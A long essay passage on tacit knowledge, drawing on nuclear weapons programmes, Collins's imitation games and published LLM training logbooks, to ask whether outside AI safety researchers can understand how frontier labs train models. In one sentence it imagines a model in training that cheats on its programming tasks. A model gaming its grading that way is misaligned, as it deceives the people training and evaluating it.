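Experienced staff also knew when to distrust a calculation. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958, and some senior people left towards the end of that period. Those who stayed came to trust their computer programs more, though they had no new explosions to check them against. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left," one interviewee recalled. After testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated the effects of aging on weapons, which cast doubt on many in the stockpile. A newcomer who had learned from the documents of those years would have learned the same mistake.

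The designers had a stake in saying this. If judgment depends on test explosions, a ban on testing would destroy it, and some of the testimony formed part of a campaign against such a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the role of tacit knowledge was not denied even by the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban, or by the computer specialists, who had reason to argue that their programs were enough. That is a reasonable defence, but the testimony may not apply to simpler weapons. Nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons that worked within narrow margins, while simpler designs are more forgiving and may need much less judgment.

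The same allowances apply to what frontier-lab staff say about their own know-how. They too benefit when people believe outsiders cannot follow their work, and know the most refined version of that work best.

### Working from a proven design

The record of later programmes is less open to this suspicion because it does not depend on what designers say about themselves. If plans were enough, a country that had them should have taken much less time than the Americans did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled the dates of the programmes, and the dates for the first five countries to test are below.

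| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Significant contact with an earlier team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British mission at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, was already working on his own design but thought a copy would be safer. He asked for 70 people, and an official questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The work took four years, slightly longer than the original project, even though Stalin gave it enormous priority. Khariton later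 said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the amount of experimental work, and that his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The scientists had particular trouble with mass production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer arrived to take charge of the engineering. The documents did help by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

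Britain had documents and also people with direct experience, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked in different divisions of Los Alamos. When an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, the written records stayed behind, so the veterans helped to write a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". The manual saved them little of that work. Planners in 1944 had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all of Britain's atomic research, including reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on the weapon alone. The veterans could list the components clearly but often did not know how the Americans had made them, because the mission had not taken part in every side of the work. Their final design also differed from the American one, because they changed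 it in 1950 over a safety concern and again in 1951.

Britain, with veterans of the original project, took five years, and the Soviet Union, with papers alone, took four. This is evidence that personal contact isn't decisive, though it may still have helped, since Britain had less money and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. But the Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much contact with an earlier design team. China's Soviet advisers included two weapons designers, whom their hosts remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the two men went home in 1960, the Chinese pieced together useful data from their shredded papers. These cases count heavily against the third step of the argument about outsiders, that know-how passes only through personal contact.

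Even these countries had other sources of tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that successful nuclear states almost never recruit foreigners for important weapons work, but often send their own first generation of scientists abroad to train. South Africa sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne, an American national laboratory, where they trained mostly in peaceful uses of nuclear energy. They then adapted those skills at home. A safety researcher who has never worked in a frontier lab may likewise have learned much of the relevant craft in a university group that trains smaller models.

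Trial and error can supply what the documents leave out. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers had ample written information, but their centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, kept failing. They had no experienced colleague who could have told them the cause in a sentence, but they eventually traced it to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the machines. The search probably took weeks.

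Pakistan's case sounds like the purest test of copying a bomb from a written design, but the evidence is thin because it comes from officials and press reports about a secret programme. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the full plans for a bomb China had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master part of it. One official remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

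The dates also include time spent producing uranium or plutonium, which nearly every programme had to do as well as design a weapon. Production usually took far more money and people than design. The workforce that built the wartime American reactors reached 45,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how many years design alone takes, and the Soviet programme's four years do not measure the time needed to make sense of Fuchs's papers.

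The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Livermore could draw on the national stock of nuclear material, so it did not have to produce its own. Staff with the right clearance could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, but poor relations between the laboratories made it hard to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

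Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its first two weapons used an untried material. They may have failed because the idea was bad. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the group could not have repeated what the records described, though it is good evidence that complete records do not equip a new group to go beyond them. Overseas programmes, which were mostly more cautious, all seem to have succeeded with their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against any strong claim that the knowledge is confined to the place where it was developed.

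MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument fits hydrogen bombs less well. Four countries followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and all but France did so faster than the Americans had. The interviewees were also more confident that explicit knowledge was adequate for the thermonuclear part of a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter most for a country's first weapon. If the same is true of AI, an outside group's first attempt to train a model by an unfamiliar method may take longer than its later ones, and so be a poor guide to them.

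### The Nth Country Experiment

In an experiment that began in the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published documents. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory wanted to know how hard the task would be for an "Nth country", the unknown next state to seek a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), an independent research organisation in Washington, has published the surviving records, most of which the government has heavily redacted.

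According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the physicists could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory to run calculations or experiments for them. The organisers kept them apart from the other staff and let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The committee answered their questions but volunteered nothing. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, compared this to a New Englander telling a tourist that the road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the other way. The physicists felt that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem. The organisers had deliberately created the same difficulty that visitors to the laser laboratories had met.

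The organisers had allowed one year, but the physicists, who worked half-time at first, took nearly three to submit a final design. Selden recalled how they "kept underestimating the time". By the end of 1966 the project had used about three person-years of work, almost half of it on writing reports. In April 1967, after a test done only on paper, the committee held a small party for them with a "Welcome to the Club" cake.

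It is disputed whether the Nth Country Experiment produced a workable bomb design. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) made the experiment widely known as proof that three young physicists without nuclear knowledge could design a working atomic bomb. Dobson recalled Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, objected in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that this was a decades-old memory of a vague remark. He cited the parts of the official review that are still legible, in which the reviewers wrote that Livermore's own calculations, using programs the three had never had, disagreed with some of their figures, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted". He concluded that there was no evidence that the experiment had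 succeeded, but also none that it had certainly failed.

Records published since then strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. Dobson and colleagues state as an unclassified fact that it was successful, and a 1967 State Department notice described the result as "a workable nuclear weapons design". In Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, Wellerstein called the heavy redactions silly, since the point of the experiment was that such secrecy would not stop even a country with three physicists from designing a weapon. But the censors removed the details that would show what the laboratory meant by success. The participants probably produced a credible design but could not predict its performance well.

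If so, the three physicists lacked what the designers of the 1980s called judgment. They thought their design was credible without a test, and only people with better programs and long experience saw how uncertain it was. An outside safety researcher could be in a similar position. She might use papers and open-weight models to work out a plausible account of how a company trained its model, but have no good way to tell how far to trust it.

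The experiment covered only part of the work of building a bomb. The organisers excluded the production of material, the engineering and the manufacture, which had caused most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also said that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer than stolen blueprints, and at least as important. MacKenzie and Spinardi could accept nearly all of this, because able people can make a lot of progress on paper before they need a factory.

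The three physicists knew that a bomb was possible, an advantage Los Alamos had lacked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, testified in 1945 that the big secret was "that the thing went off" (quoted in Burr 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear Proliferation*). MacKenzie and Spinardi give examples of how this knowledge influenced other countries. The Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top priority in 1945, and Britain's test in 1952 persuaded many in France that a country of its size could build a bomb. A rival can learn that a bomb is possible without contact with its makers or access to any documents.

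### Delay and black boxes

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that many specialties each hold part of the knowledge, and that it changes over time rather than dying with its last holders. The British case supports his first point, since more than twenty people from across Los Alamos could not reassemble the whole. A researcher who spends three months with one team at a frontier lab will presumably bring back only that team's share. On the second point, MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves expected designers to rely more on simulation once testing ended, so their successors would have different skills and not simply fewer. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and governance.

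*The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, reviews much of the same history and concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and not a show stopper. A programme without this knowledge will probably fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but a determined state with enough time and money will succeed in building a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi had made much the same point by comparing tacit knowledge to friction.

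Dennis was writing for people who want to stop the spread of weapons, and they value a delay of several years because diplomats can use it. The same delay hurts outside safety researchers, because their account of a training method can go out of date, whereas a state that gets its bomb in nine years instead of three still has a bomb. The nuclear record therefore somewhat supports the fourth step of the argument, that outsiders cannot rebuild know-how in time, but weakens the third. Its support for the fourth step is limited because testing a training method doesn't require building reactors first.

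Black-boxing also shortens delays. Dennis's example is PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, which makes many copies of a stretch of DNA. In the early days, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", the one person there who could get the reaction to work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and users now only need to learn to operate it. Particle accelerators changed in a similar way. In the 1930s, groups often could not build a cyclotron, an early type of accelerator, without a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though his laboratory had published many papers. Companies can now buy sophisticated accelerators for industrial use.

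Iraq tried to make up for missing skills with money and equipment, with less success. Its weapons programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, and it had generous funding, many trained scientists and ample computing power. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly and bought specialised machines and software from Western companies. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found at least five designs, each an improvement on the one before, but no final one. Part of the delay was due to an Israeli air raid in 1981, which wrecked the reactor that was probably meant to supply material for the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi also blame a shortage of skilled people.

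A PCR machine carries out the whole procedure, whereas Iraq bought separate tools and still had to learn how to make them work together. Similarly, a published AI program that runs an entire training job with tested settings helps an outsider more than excellent components whose settings she still has to find.

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan is said to have promised Libya a complete, ready-to-run system for making nuclear weapons, and Libya apparently hoped to get it. The complete system does not appear to have arrived. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for all the skills it lacked.

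## Gravitational-wave physics and expertise without practice

The laser builders and the weapons programmes had to make something work, whereas outside safety researchers more often have to judge what others have made, which may take a different skill. Harry Collins came to think so in the late 1990s, while studying physicists who hoped to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. He had no physics degree and could not do their calculations or help build their instruments. But over coffee and dinner, he discussed technical problems with them much as they did with each other.

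Collins and Robert Evans, a colleague at Cardiff University, called this ability interactional expertise in a 2002 paper, *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, and built a wider theory around it in their 2007 book, *Rethinking Expertise*. They contrasted it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field. Practitioners normally have both. If an outsider can acquire interactional expertise without contributory expertise, she may not need to work at a frontier lab, though she may still need personal contact with one, as in the third step of the argument about outsiders.

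### Learning to talk physics

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) explains that the idea depends on a difference between groups and individuals. A society in which nobody played tennis could not have developed the language of tennis, but one person in a society of players could learn from them what the game involves without ever holding a racket. She would still be unable to play, since conversation teaches only an understanding of a practice. Collins and Evans think that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for technical judgement. Their boldest version of the claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that no purely verbal test could distinguish a practitioner from someone who had learned as much as possible through talk.

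They mean spoken language, learned among the people who use it. They think it carries tacit knowledge, which people pick up by taking part, as children do, and that textbooks and classrooms can't replace taking part.

An argument from 2000 illustrates the level of expertise they mean. Barry Barish directed LIGO, an American project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. The team had a prototype with 40-metre arms, and a disaffected scientist on the project believed it needed more basic research on noise, the disturbances that can hide a signal. When Collins put this case to Barish, Barish answered that the prototype had already brought the noise down to the level the big machines needed, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

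Collins found a possible gap in this argument when he asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, which the big machines would need to get enough laser light. It had not. Barish said that "of course" the new arrangement could bring new noise, though he expected only technical noise, which can be removed with hard work. In notes for his readers, Collins stopped the transcript just before his question and invited them to guess it. He thought that readers who could not guess it had less interactional expertise than he did, however well they had followed his explanation of the physics.

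Collins did not think the exchange entitled him to a say in the project, because Barish had to act on his own judgement and answer for it, while nothing depended on Collins's opinion.

### The imitation games

To test whether he had this expertise, Collins adapted the parlour game behind Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a hidden player pretends to be something he is not. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the result. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. An intermediary relayed the messages to hide the addresses, and the rules banned mathematical questions, according to *Studies of Expertise and Experience*. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins.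 Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

The physics test was small, with one candidate and nine judges, and the candidate may have passed because the judges were careless or the questions were so easy that any clever person could have answered them. Other games run by the same researchers help to rule this out. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports them alongside the physics test. Each game had a judge, a second member of the judge's group who answered honestly, and a pretender from outside the group. Colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges with normal colour vision could not pick them out. People without perfect pitch, the ability to recognise a musical note by ear alone, failed when they pretended to have it.

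Neither group of pretenders had the perception it claimed, but the groups differed in their experience of other people's talk, as Cardiff University's *Publications* explains in a summary of the work. Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while few people spend much time with someone who has perfect pitch. The games therefore serve as a control for the physics test, since they show that judges can catch a pretender who has not been immersed in the talk, and that after such immersion a pretender can pass without the underlying ability.

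*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which blind people pretended to be sighted and sighted people pretended to be blind. The blind people did better, probably because they live among the sighted, while most sighted people seldom talk to anyone who is blind. If quick wits were enough to pass, the two groups should have done about equally well.

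In 2015 Collins took a second physics test, this time with eight questions, partly to find out how much he had forgotten, since he had been going to only about one meeting a year. Eight other people answered the same questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers received all 72 answers in random order and gave each between one and four points, so the highest possible total was 32.

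| Who answered | Average score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from two social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

When gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers, Collins scored close to the specialists, while physicists from neighbouring fields scored only slightly higher than the social scientists. The best of these neighbouring physicists wrote that he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for committees and semi-popular articles. This is the closest the gravitational-wave work comes to comparing talking with reading, and the result favours talking. But these physicists are not a fair match for a safety researcher who reads the literature full-time, because they had followed the field only in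 passing, while Collins had spent about ten years going to nearly every conference it held.

### Objections to the tests

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who helped run the colour-blind games as a doctoral student, later became a critic. He and Francisco Lima argued that nobody had produced an example of interactional expertise gained from talk alone. Collins had visited all the detector sites, so he may have learned from what he saw there. Ribeiro's own fieldwork supported their argument. He had studied interpreters who helped a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to a Brazilian one, and they had spent a great deal of time close to the steel-making.

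Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that being near the work speeds up learning but isn't necessary for it. A visitor to a gravitational-wave detector sees long concrete covers, steel tubes and screens full of incomprehensible displays, and learns almost nothing about how the detector works. They also describe a smaller detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed light bouncing off the inside of the tube. Collins's host told him that this was wrong, because shaking the tube did not change the output. Collins repeated this to LIGO's project manager, who changed his mind even though he had not shaken the tube, and Collins can't remember whether he himself had.

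Collins and Evans's best evidence comes from blind people, who cannot learn by watching. They had expected the strong hypothesis to fail here and were surprised when it did not. One participant, blind since early childhood, was asked how accurately a person could judge where a tennis ball landed, and replied that players are seldom in line with the line they are judging and that nobody could see a gap of one millimetre. Collins and Evans admit that the experiment was imperfect, since these participants had once been able to see. A later study, reported in The Psychologist, avoided that problem by testing 20 people blind from birth. They had a rich understanding of colour, which the researchers attributed to language alone. Unlike the colour of a strawberry, though, the details of a training run do not come up in ordinary conversation.

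People can probably learn a good deal from talk alone, but nobody has shown that they can learn everything that way. The disagreement makes a small practical difference to safety researchers. If Ribeiro and Lima are right, an outsider should watch a team at work as well as talk to its members. Neither side thinks papers alone would be enough.

*Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of the 2007 book, asks what it means to learn the language of a way of life one cannot fully join. Someone might pass the test through fluency without understanding. The conditions also favoured Collins, because the organisers edited out signs of style and nobody asked personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate. Collins and Evans answer that they never made the game a requirement for interactional expertise, and that the editing was meant to keep the judges' attention on the physics. They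 use "understanding" to mean what a person can show in conversation.

One of Collins's mistakes may be better evidence of his understanding than his score. He both answered the 2015 questions and marked everyone's answers, and he thought the physicists were wrong about why a detector should go underground. He believed the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air, which alters its gravitational pull on the mirrors. This had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. Collins had understood the physics of 2005 and missed the later change, a mistake that someone who had only memorised phrases would be unlikely to make.

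Ribeiro and Lima also argued that the game measures the judge's skill more than the pretender's. For example, colour-blind people know that others imagine them reading traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can use a question about traffic lights to trap a pretender. Collins and Evans now accept that all three players affect the result. They add that a colour-blind judge must have learned what other people believe by talking to them, which is itself interactional expertise. Arsal and colleagues reduced the judge's influence by setting the only question themselves, about crossing a street, and showing judges one answer at a time. They still found evidence that people can pick up a group's tacit knowledge by spending time with it.

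The judge's own expertise matters a great deal. In the 2015 test, the social scientists who were new to the subject gave all four groups between 17 and 20 points, so they could not tell specialists from amateurs. A safety researcher therefore cannot learn much about her own grasp of model training by impressing a funder or other outsiders, and needs people who train models to question her.

### Knowing which papers to ignore

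Other physicists had rejected Joseph Weber's early claims to have detected gravitational waves. In 1996 he published a paper that linked his old signals to bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, and an outsider might have thought it worth a Nobel Prize. When Collins asked people in the field about it, he found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so low that his colleagues did not think the paper needed an answer. Because nobody published a refutation, someone who knew the field only from its journals could not have known that physicists were ignoring the paper.

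Thabo Mbeki made a far more serious error of this kind as president of South Africa. He read scientific papers on the toxicity of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby, and barred its use for that purpose in public hospitals and clinics. Martin Weinel, in an abstract listed by Cardiff University, argues that Mbeki could not tell from his reading that the papers' arguments came from a few mavericks whom mainstream scientists had rejected. Weinel describes the consequences as tragic for tens of thousands of babies.

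A field can also be wrong about whom to ignore. Staff at a frontier lab may dismiss a safety worry because nobody they respect takes it seriously, and an outsider may be useful because she does. But before she spends a year on it, she should know that they have dismissed it and why.

This sense of whom to believe fades without regular contact, and it takes longer to restore than technical knowledge. Collins saved 104 emails that the physicists sent in the first two days after the first accepted signal arrived in September 2015. He knew roughly 20 of the 45 senders, and estimated that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could fill a technical gap with a short conversation or a few emails, but getting to know the new people, with their strengths and biases, would take years. Collins had let his contact lapse in a field where one answer took a decade to go out of date. In AI,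 where labs replace their models within months, an outsider could probably lose touch much faster.

Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed a looser standard that would count anyone who can interact "interestingly and productively" with practitioners, partly to bring more of the people a decision affects into technical debates. Collins and Evans object that strong feelings and a large stake do not amount to expertise, and give the example of parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their children's autism. They suggest asking how much time a person has spent in conversation with the experts. This measure is rough, but a funder or a lab could apply it to someone who claims to know how frontier models are made.

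### Transactional knowledge

People in different specialties can also work together while understanding each other much less. Sims, the Los Alamos sociologist, describes transactional knowledge, the skill that lets people in two specialties bargain without sharing each other's know-how. With the scratched weapon parts, for example, the factory had to know which flaws to report, and the designer had to know what sort of answer the factory could use. Neither the machinist nor the designer had to be able to do the other's job.

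Collins and Evans expect more of specialists whose jobs depend closely on one another. They think these specialists must understand each other's work, and that they do so through a common language. Ribeiro's study of interpreters fits poorly with this view. He found that not fully understanding each other sometimes helped the Japanese and Brazilian steelmakers work together, because the language barrier let the interpreters keep clashing beliefs and customs from causing open conflict.

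An outside tester and a lab's training team also have to negotiate which version of a model she receives, for how long, and what result would count as a failure. She can negotiate well while knowing little about how the team trains a model, but she may secure good access to the wrong thing. If she does not know that the team changes a model's behaviour late in training, for instance, she may accept an early version and report on a model that no customer will use.

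### Which safety work needs which expertise

Directors of large scientific projects routinely make technical decisions in fields where they have never done research, and scientists accept those decisions. Collins and Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, put this down to interactional expertise combined with what they call referred expertise, experience of doing similar work in another science. Many outside safety researchers have experience of that kind, since they have trained smaller models or designed tests of their own. On this evidence, interactional expertise should be enough for several tasks, provided that the outsider also has the ordinary research skills they call for:

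- *Reviewing a safety claim.* If a lab reports that a model rarely deceives people, a reviewer should ask whether the tests used the same tools, instructions and length of task as the finished product. Collins's question to Barish about power recycling was of this type. She may also need statistics, which the imitation games left out.
- *Choosing research questions.* She has to know which problems the labs have already solved, which they have given up on, and which they have never considered. Talk of this kind may also help a well-connected outsider to guess how far ahead the insiders are.
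- *Setting standards.* Someone who drafts a rule for testing models needs to know what a training team can measure in practice and which requirements it could satisfy without making anything safer.

Fixing a production training run requires contributory expertise. If a model in training starts to cheat on its programming tasks, someone has to find the cause among many recent changes, decide whether to stop the run, and alter the grading without damaging what the model has already learned. An interactional expert could follow the team's discussion and might ask a useful question, but she could not make the repair, just as Collins could not have aligned LIGO's mirrors.

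The ability to ask good questions may matter more when public safety is at stake. Collins imagined that gravitational waves turned out to cause cancer in people who lived near power lines. He argued that scientists who have to act tend to set aside their remaining doubts, and that an outsider who understood the field could press them to tell decision-makers about those doubts. AIDS activists in the United States are a real but disputed precedent. Collins and Evans believe they influenced treatment research partly because they had learned to talk with the scientists, but Steven Epstein, the sociologist who studied the activists, thinks this mattered less.

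An outsider who wants contributory expertise needs a place on a team that trains large models, or enough computing power to train one herself, ideally with experienced people nearby to correct her. Interactional expertise takes much less money but a lot of time. Collins needed nearly a decade, though a machine-learning researcher already speaks most of the language and should be much quicker. She would have to talk regularly with people who are training models now about their current problems, to learn which published results they trust and which methods they have dropped. She could read about a dropped method for years without learning that anyone had stopped using it.

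Learning a field through conversation also requires people who are free to talk. The gravitational-wave physicists let Collins into their meetings and copied him into their emails. A frontier lab's staff may be bound by confidentiality, and like the laser builders, they can be friendly to a visitor and still leave things out. If they can discuss only methods that the lab has already replaced, an outside researcher will become fluent in those methods and may mark a correct answer wrong, as Collins did with the wind and the mirrors.

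## Large training runs and what their logbooks record

Researchers who cannot talk to the people training models can sometimes read what they wrote down. A few teams have published logbooks, retrospectives and intermediate versions of their models, which show what staff did when a run went wrong. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that complete logbooks have come out only "on rare occasions". The frontier labs publish no such logs for their current models, so the record comes from older models by Meta and from open projects, which release their data and code along with the finished model.

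Each step of pre-training processes one batch of text and changes the weights once. The loss measures how bad the model's predictions were. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 per cent. Staff expect the loss to fall slowly for weeks. They regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so they can go back to it.

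### Hardware failures and restarts

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 graphics processors (GPUs) and released the logbook. *OPT* (2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, staff paused the run and tested the machines for faults. They replaced more than 100 machines in all, and estimated that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. When the loss climbed and stayed high, they usually lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and restarted the run, according to *COPUS* (2026). They also changed other settings mid-run and kept the changes that seemed to help.

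Two years later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on a far larger cluster. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. More than 90 per cent of the run's time still went to useful training, because software handled most of the recovery. Staff also noticed that training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because midday heat affected the chips.

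A more recent ByteDance system detected more than 38,000 explicit failures over three months on 9,600 GPUs but kept training productive 97 per cent of the time, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Courses now cover how to keep a run going too. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, set aside about an hour of a course at Argonne National Laboratory for the subject, including checkpoints and automatic restarts.

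Nearly all of this knowledge only saves money, because a run that stops and resumes from a checkpoint should produce much the same model, only later. The exception is knowledge about chips that keep working but return wrong numbers. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes injecting such faults on purpose. Some caused small, brief jumps in the loss that looked just like normal training. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports faulty chips that gave no error code, which the team tried to catch by running large test calculations at the start of each run.

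### How one team dealt with loss spikes

A sudden jump in the loss, or loss spike, is harder to interpret than a dead machine because a chart of the loss does not show what caused it. Bad hardware or strange data can cause a spike. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, traces two early spikes to text with very little variety, such as a single token repeated from beginning to end. The optimiser, the part of the program that decides how to change the weights, may also rely on outdated information and take too large a step. Or the design of the model may let some internal values grow until the calculation becomes unstable.

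Teams used different rules of thumb to recover from loss spikes. Google's PaLM team went back about 100 training steps and skipped the data that had set off the spike. The Falcon team skipped a billion tokens.

Marin, an open project at Stanford University, has published an unusually full account of one training run. In 2025 it was training a 32-billion-parameter model with a recipe that had worked for an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's loss spiked far more often but recovered quickly each time. After the project posted a chart of the loss, some people replied that the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. Marin recorded this conflicting advice in its working notes.

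The team carried on but took more measurements. Spikes tended to follow large gradients, the signals the optimiser uses to calculate each change to the weights. Gradients normally measured about 0.2, but the program capped them at 1.0, so around step 56,000 the team lowered the cap to 0.2. The spikes continued. Around step 72,000 the team began to cap the weight changes themselves. Then, on a tip from Luca Soldaini, who works on the open OLMo models, it skipped any step whose change was unusually large. At best this made the spikes milder.

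Around step 80,000, the loss spiked and then settled at a higher level than before, an event recorded in the notes as "the Bad Spike". The team rebuilt the optimiser's record of earlier steps, which stabilised the run for a few thousand steps. They also tried a different optimiser, which seemed to work until the loss began to climb. Because neither fix lasted, the team concluded that the problem was in the model's attention layers.

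Attention layers weight earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one. The relevance score is proportional to the product of a query vector and a key vector, q·k, and can become extreme if the vectors grow. QK-Norm rescales both vectors to a standard size before multiplying them. The team added it to the partly trained model at step 80,000. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens and did not spike again.

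The team knew about this remedy, which was already in print, but had left it out because the smaller model and a trial run with 70 billion parameters had been stable without it. The notes read, "We just thought it wasn't a necessary idea, not for us." The team had the explicit knowledge but misjudged whether it applied to their run. Personal contact did not correct the mistake, since some of the people they trusted were reassuring them. Similarly, a helpful laboratory had taught the laser builders to machine their electrodes far too precisely.

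Marin then recorded the lesson that capping and skipping soften spikes but cannot replace a design change at this scale. The evidence is a single run, and the retrospective notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm. Marin also keeps a public list, *Selected Experiment Reports*, in which many experiments end with a one-line conclusion, such as which setting to use from then on.

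### From rules to software

Other teams have automated the routine part of the response. The system in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) skips the update when it detects a spike and mixes the data back in at random for later use. A university institute in Abu Dhabi built a monitor for the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Every half hour it checks the recent losses. If ten steps in a row are above 0.97 and at least one is above 1.2, it returns the run to the last checkpoint before the trouble. These thresholds suit only this run, and someone has to reset them if the normal loss shifts.

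The monitor did not always succeed. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, which is worse than the loss of about 12.4 from assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The run restarted from step 199,500, but the spike kept returning at almost the same place until the team went back to step 196,000. Soon afterwards, the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, and it got past the problem only after restarting from step 200,000. The team had deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts. When a run keeps failing at the same point, an engineer steps in and decides how far back to go.

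The K2 team found that, across its largest run, large gradients helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, when the spike may already have begun. Marin had treated large gradients as a warning of spikes, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a similar pattern.

Some teams hardly need to know how to treat spikes. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a spike. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one, and credits fixes that the team found through detailed monitoring. If good design and monitoring prevent spikes, experience in treating them will become much less valuable, as a technician's "golden hands" did once laboratories could buy PCR machines.

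### A bug that the loss did not show

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, trained SmolLM3 on 384 GPUs. The company's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says research reports leave out "the 2 a.m. dataloader debugging sessions", and describes several of them. One began when training slowed sharply within hours of the launch. The staff blamed the storage system and moved the data, but the slowdowns continued. They then reproduced the problem on a single machine, which ruled out a hardware fault, and found that it grew worse when they set a longer run. The cause was a new data loader (the code that feeds text to the model), which built an index that grew with the length of the run.

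They went back to the loader they had used for the previous model, SmolLM2. The loss now looked noisier, which reminded them of a bug they had found a few years earlier. The loader was reading long documents straight through, so one poor document could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the data and launched again.

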